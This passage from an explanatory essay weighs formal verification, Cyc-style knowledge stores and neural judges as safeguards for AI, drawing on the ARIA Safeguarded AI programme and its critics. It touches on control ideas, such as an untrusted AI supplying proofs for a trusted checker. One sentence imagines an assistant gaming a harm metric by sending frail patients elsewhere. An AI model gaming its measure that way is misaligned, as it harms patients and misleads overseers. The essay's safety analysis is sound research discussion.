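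An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

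(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.01% gives about 90%, and an ε of 0.1% gives about 37%. But somebody has to supply ε, and there are no data to estimate it from when nobody has seen the danger before.

### Forty years of writing down common sense

The longest-running attempt to build a very broad store of knowledge is Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that language models produce plausible text without reliable knowledge behind it, whereas Cyc can show every step of its reasoning and the source of every rule. For example, Cyc can work out that a person watching their daughter's first step is probably smiling, from rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile".

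Such rules have exceptions, so Lenat and Marcus call Cyc's derivations arguments rather than proofs. If an argument depends on ten independent rules that each hold 95% of the time, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and usually prefers the more specific ones. This is a sensible way to reason about an open-ended world, but it gives up the guarantee of proof that made a solver attractive as a gate.

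Cyc also took about 2,000 person-years to build. Liu, in *Cyc*, counts 30 million rules and $200 million, and judges the project a failure. That is under $7 and roughly eight minutes of work per rule, but common sense needs an enormous number of rules. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that even after three decades, Cyc's makers had to interview experts and read internal documents for each new client. This problem, called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, also limited the rule-based "expert systems" of earlier decades to narrow subjects.

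A large store is hard to search as well. Cyc has over 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, and it used to have a general theorem prover as a last resort. The team switched the prover off about ten years before the paper, after it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Like Prolog, Cyc can therefore miss conclusions that follow from its own rules.

### Does cheap drafting remove the bottleneck?

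Lenat and Marcus suggested that language models could draft rules for Cyc. When somebody asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the formula looked nearly right at first, but it represented the date as the thing that touched the object. Current models are much better at this. Amazon's software extracted 1,467 rules from 274 pages, so software can now do most of the work of writing a first draft.

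People still have to review the draft. If an expert needs two minutes per rule, reviewing Amazon's 1,467 rules would take about 49 hours, which is manageable for many companies. A store the size of Cyc would take a million hours, or about 500 person-years. These estimates are optimistic because some errors only appear when rules are read together, as with the airline's rules on denied boarding.

The airline and tax experiments suggest that human work on the rules still matters. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, Ammann (2026) expects reviewing to matter more as AI writes more proofs, because "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Easier formalization has therefore moved the bottleneck from writing to reviewing, and in a narrow field it has also made the total work much smaller.

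AI can also help review specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it criticise a specification or find cases where two candidate specifications differ. The solver in the dialysis experiment did something similar. But this helps only with considerations that the reviewer has raised or that appear in the source text or the model's output.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

A specification that forbids harm needs a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the word is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. If a designer substitutes something easier to measure, a capable system may improve the measure without reducing the harm, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, if a pharmacy defined harm as a hospital admission within 30 days, its assistant could reduce recorded admissions by sending frail patients elsewhere. The definition therefore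 has to become more accurate as the system becomes more capable.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer several ways around this. Designers can define safety separately for each use, for example by limiting a molecule's toxicity. They can define it for a whole system, since "the car must not hit anyone" is easier to formalize than "the camera recognises every pedestrian". They can also forbid more than necessary, which makes the system somewhat less useful. Finally, a neural network can classify cases as harmful or not while formal logic handles the rest. But the guarantee then covers only the logic, as it did when a small model assessed the tone of a fitness app's messages.

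They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is true of many training methods, but people can judge individual cases without a formal statement, as juries do when they decide what was reasonable. Those judgements do not guarantee anything about the next case.

Lenat and Marcus accept that people will never fully agree on an AI system's ethical principles. They propose different sets of principles for different contexts, and anyone the system affects could inspect them all. An auditor could then see which principles led to a decision, but somebody would still have to choose which set applies to Maria.

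### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers formally verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

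Dickson next argues that the most serious threats involve bodies and minds, which are too complex to model. On this view, predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Researchers also lack the necessary measurements. A multi-year project at Google mapped only about a millionth of a brain. Even a valid proof about a DNA synthesis machine would not show that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

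A commenter on Dickson's essay calls this objection a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That needs a list of pathogens, not a simulated body. However, they also describe a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that its risk of harmful uses stays below a limit. Dickson's objection holds against that broader aim. The narrower aim looks feasible, but its list could have the same gap as Maria's interaction table, since a newly designed pathogen would not be on it.

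Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gave a different answer in the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's essay. He argued that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify every possible system. An untrusted AI could supply a design with a proof, and a trusted program would check the proof. Another commenter replied that this works for a program's own behaviour but not for its effects elsewhere. One can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is unclear how one would even specify that its ordinary requests never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Similarly, the pharmacy can prove that its assistant never approves a listed interaction, but not that its approvals never hurt anyone.

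When pressed, Omohundro described a more limited goal, protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, for example by proving that cryptographic keys cannot leak. The questioner accepted this as a potentially useful supplement to work on AI systems themselves. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. Dickson also supports verifying the code of critical systems. The two sides therefore agree more than their titles suggest, and disagree mainly about the open-ended cases.

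Omohundro also repeated a forecast that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, which has come true. This does little to answer Dickson, who already expected AI to help with proofs but doubted it would soon help enough with modelling biology or collecting the data.

### A programme that changed its target

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024, at first under Dalrymple. The original aims of its Safeguarded AI programme were to show that AI could deliver economic benefits in critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

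In November 2025 ARIA ended its search for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the necessary skills. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that £18 million went instead to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

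The programme's first focus is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Engineers can write down what a firewall should let through far more easily than what counts as harm. The focus on cybersecurity moves the programme towards problems that suit formal methods, but ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to politics, not to a failed attempt at the harder problem. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge its results.

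Some interest in the broader goal remains. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area but cautions that sound models based on physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

### Would a better judge be enough?

If nobody can define harm, a very capable model could judge each case instead. In *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, Zappa (2026) disagrees with this view but fairly presents the argument that training may teach large models to verify their own claims, while the effort of maintaining an explicit store may grow faster than its benefits.

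Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a trained model cannot replace a formal check, and use Sudoku as their main example. The neural network SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it was trained on, but only 3.2% when the puzzles had fewer digits filled in. The best purely neural system they cite solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles. An ordinary program can check a finished grid in less than a microsecond. Kong and colleagues would therefore release a network's answer only if it passes the check, and otherwise call a conventional solver, so that every grid the system releases is valid even if the network is unreliable.

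Larger models should make fewer mistakes, but Kong and colleagues reply that accuracy describes a set of answers, whereas a user needs to know whether a particular answer is right. A judge that is right 99.9% of the time cannot identify the 0.1% of cases it gets wrong. They say a purely neural system would refute their position if it broke the rules in under 1% of cases on an unfamiliar test chosen in advance. That threshold is strange for this argument, since a system could meet it and still give no certificate for any single answer.

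The argument is convincing for Sudoku, but Kong and colleagues limit it to problems where people can specify the rules, checking takes little effort and violations do serious harm. "Do no harm" fails the first condition. In another of their examples, GPT-4's score on a programming benchmark rose from 80% to 91% with the help of tests it had written itself. The check there is already weaker than in Sudoku, because a program can pass such tests and still be incorrect.

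For problems whose rules cannot all be written down, they recommend checking whatever can be formalized. In drug discovery, a solver could enforce the rules of chemical bonding while a neural network estimates toxicity. They call this partial certification "strictly better than zero certification". The prescribing experiment suggests that this is true only if users keep checking the uncertified parts.

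Better models may well become the best available judges of open-ended cases. On Amazon's benchmark, three model judges already did about as well as a solver with a single translation. But an auditor cannot rerun their judgements from stated premises. Zappa's main concern is whether a model knows when to decline. He would abandon his claim that general competence needs an external store if a system without one reliably passed all his tests, which include refusing questions beyond its knowledge. The agents in the AgentAbstain study fell far short of that, though developers have since released newer models.

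### Declaring where the store ends

A design between a complete formal model and an unaided judge uses a solver only for the cases that people have formalized. Those cases are hard to recognise because a store does not normally record what it leaves out. Zappa proposes that the store's maintainers declare, in a form that software can read, each region's source, version and date, and whether the region is complete. The system would work out which regions a question needs and, if it refused to answer, name the missing one.

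The pharmacy could use such a declaration to combine the two ways of reading a missing entry. Let D be the store and R the set of statements for which its maintainers declare it complete. For a statement A, such as "drugs A and B interact", the answer is

- true, if A follows from D
- false, if A does not follow from D but belongs to R
- unknown, in every other case.

Suppose pharmacists have checked all 19,900 pairs of the 200 drugs they stock. One declaration then replaces separate entries for the safe pairs. If drug B is new and nobody has checked it, the assistant reports that the table does not cover it and refers Maria's prescription to a pharmacist.

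The declaration can be wrong or out of date, and a false claim of completeness would lead to the same wrong approval as before. Nobody can derive the declaration from the store, so people have to review it too. Zappa has not yet built this part of the design, and he leaves open how large a region can be before refusals become unreliable. A region called "interactions" may be too broad if some interactions depend on the dose, but a separate region for every dose could take too much work to maintain.

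A declaration also helps only with the topics that a query raises. If the assistant asks only about interactions, nothing will reveal that the region for kidney function is missing. The pharmacy could instead require certain regions for every approval, such as interactions, dose, kidney function and allergies. Anything the store does not cover would go to a pharmacist or, for minor matters, to a model. That list would also be a written rule, so somebody would have to notice when it needs another item.

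The record should then show who or what decided each part. Zappa would label every conclusion with the method that produced it, because there is no principled way to combine a proof with a model's estimate into a single verdict. A screen might show "Interactions: checked by solver. Kidney function: judged by pharmacist."

The system also needs a safe response for cases that fall outside the boundary. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot switch off in traffic when its assumptions fail, so it needs a simpler, trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Refusing a prescription can be equally dangerous if the patient needs insulin that night, and referring that patient to a pharmacist is safe only if one is available to take the case.
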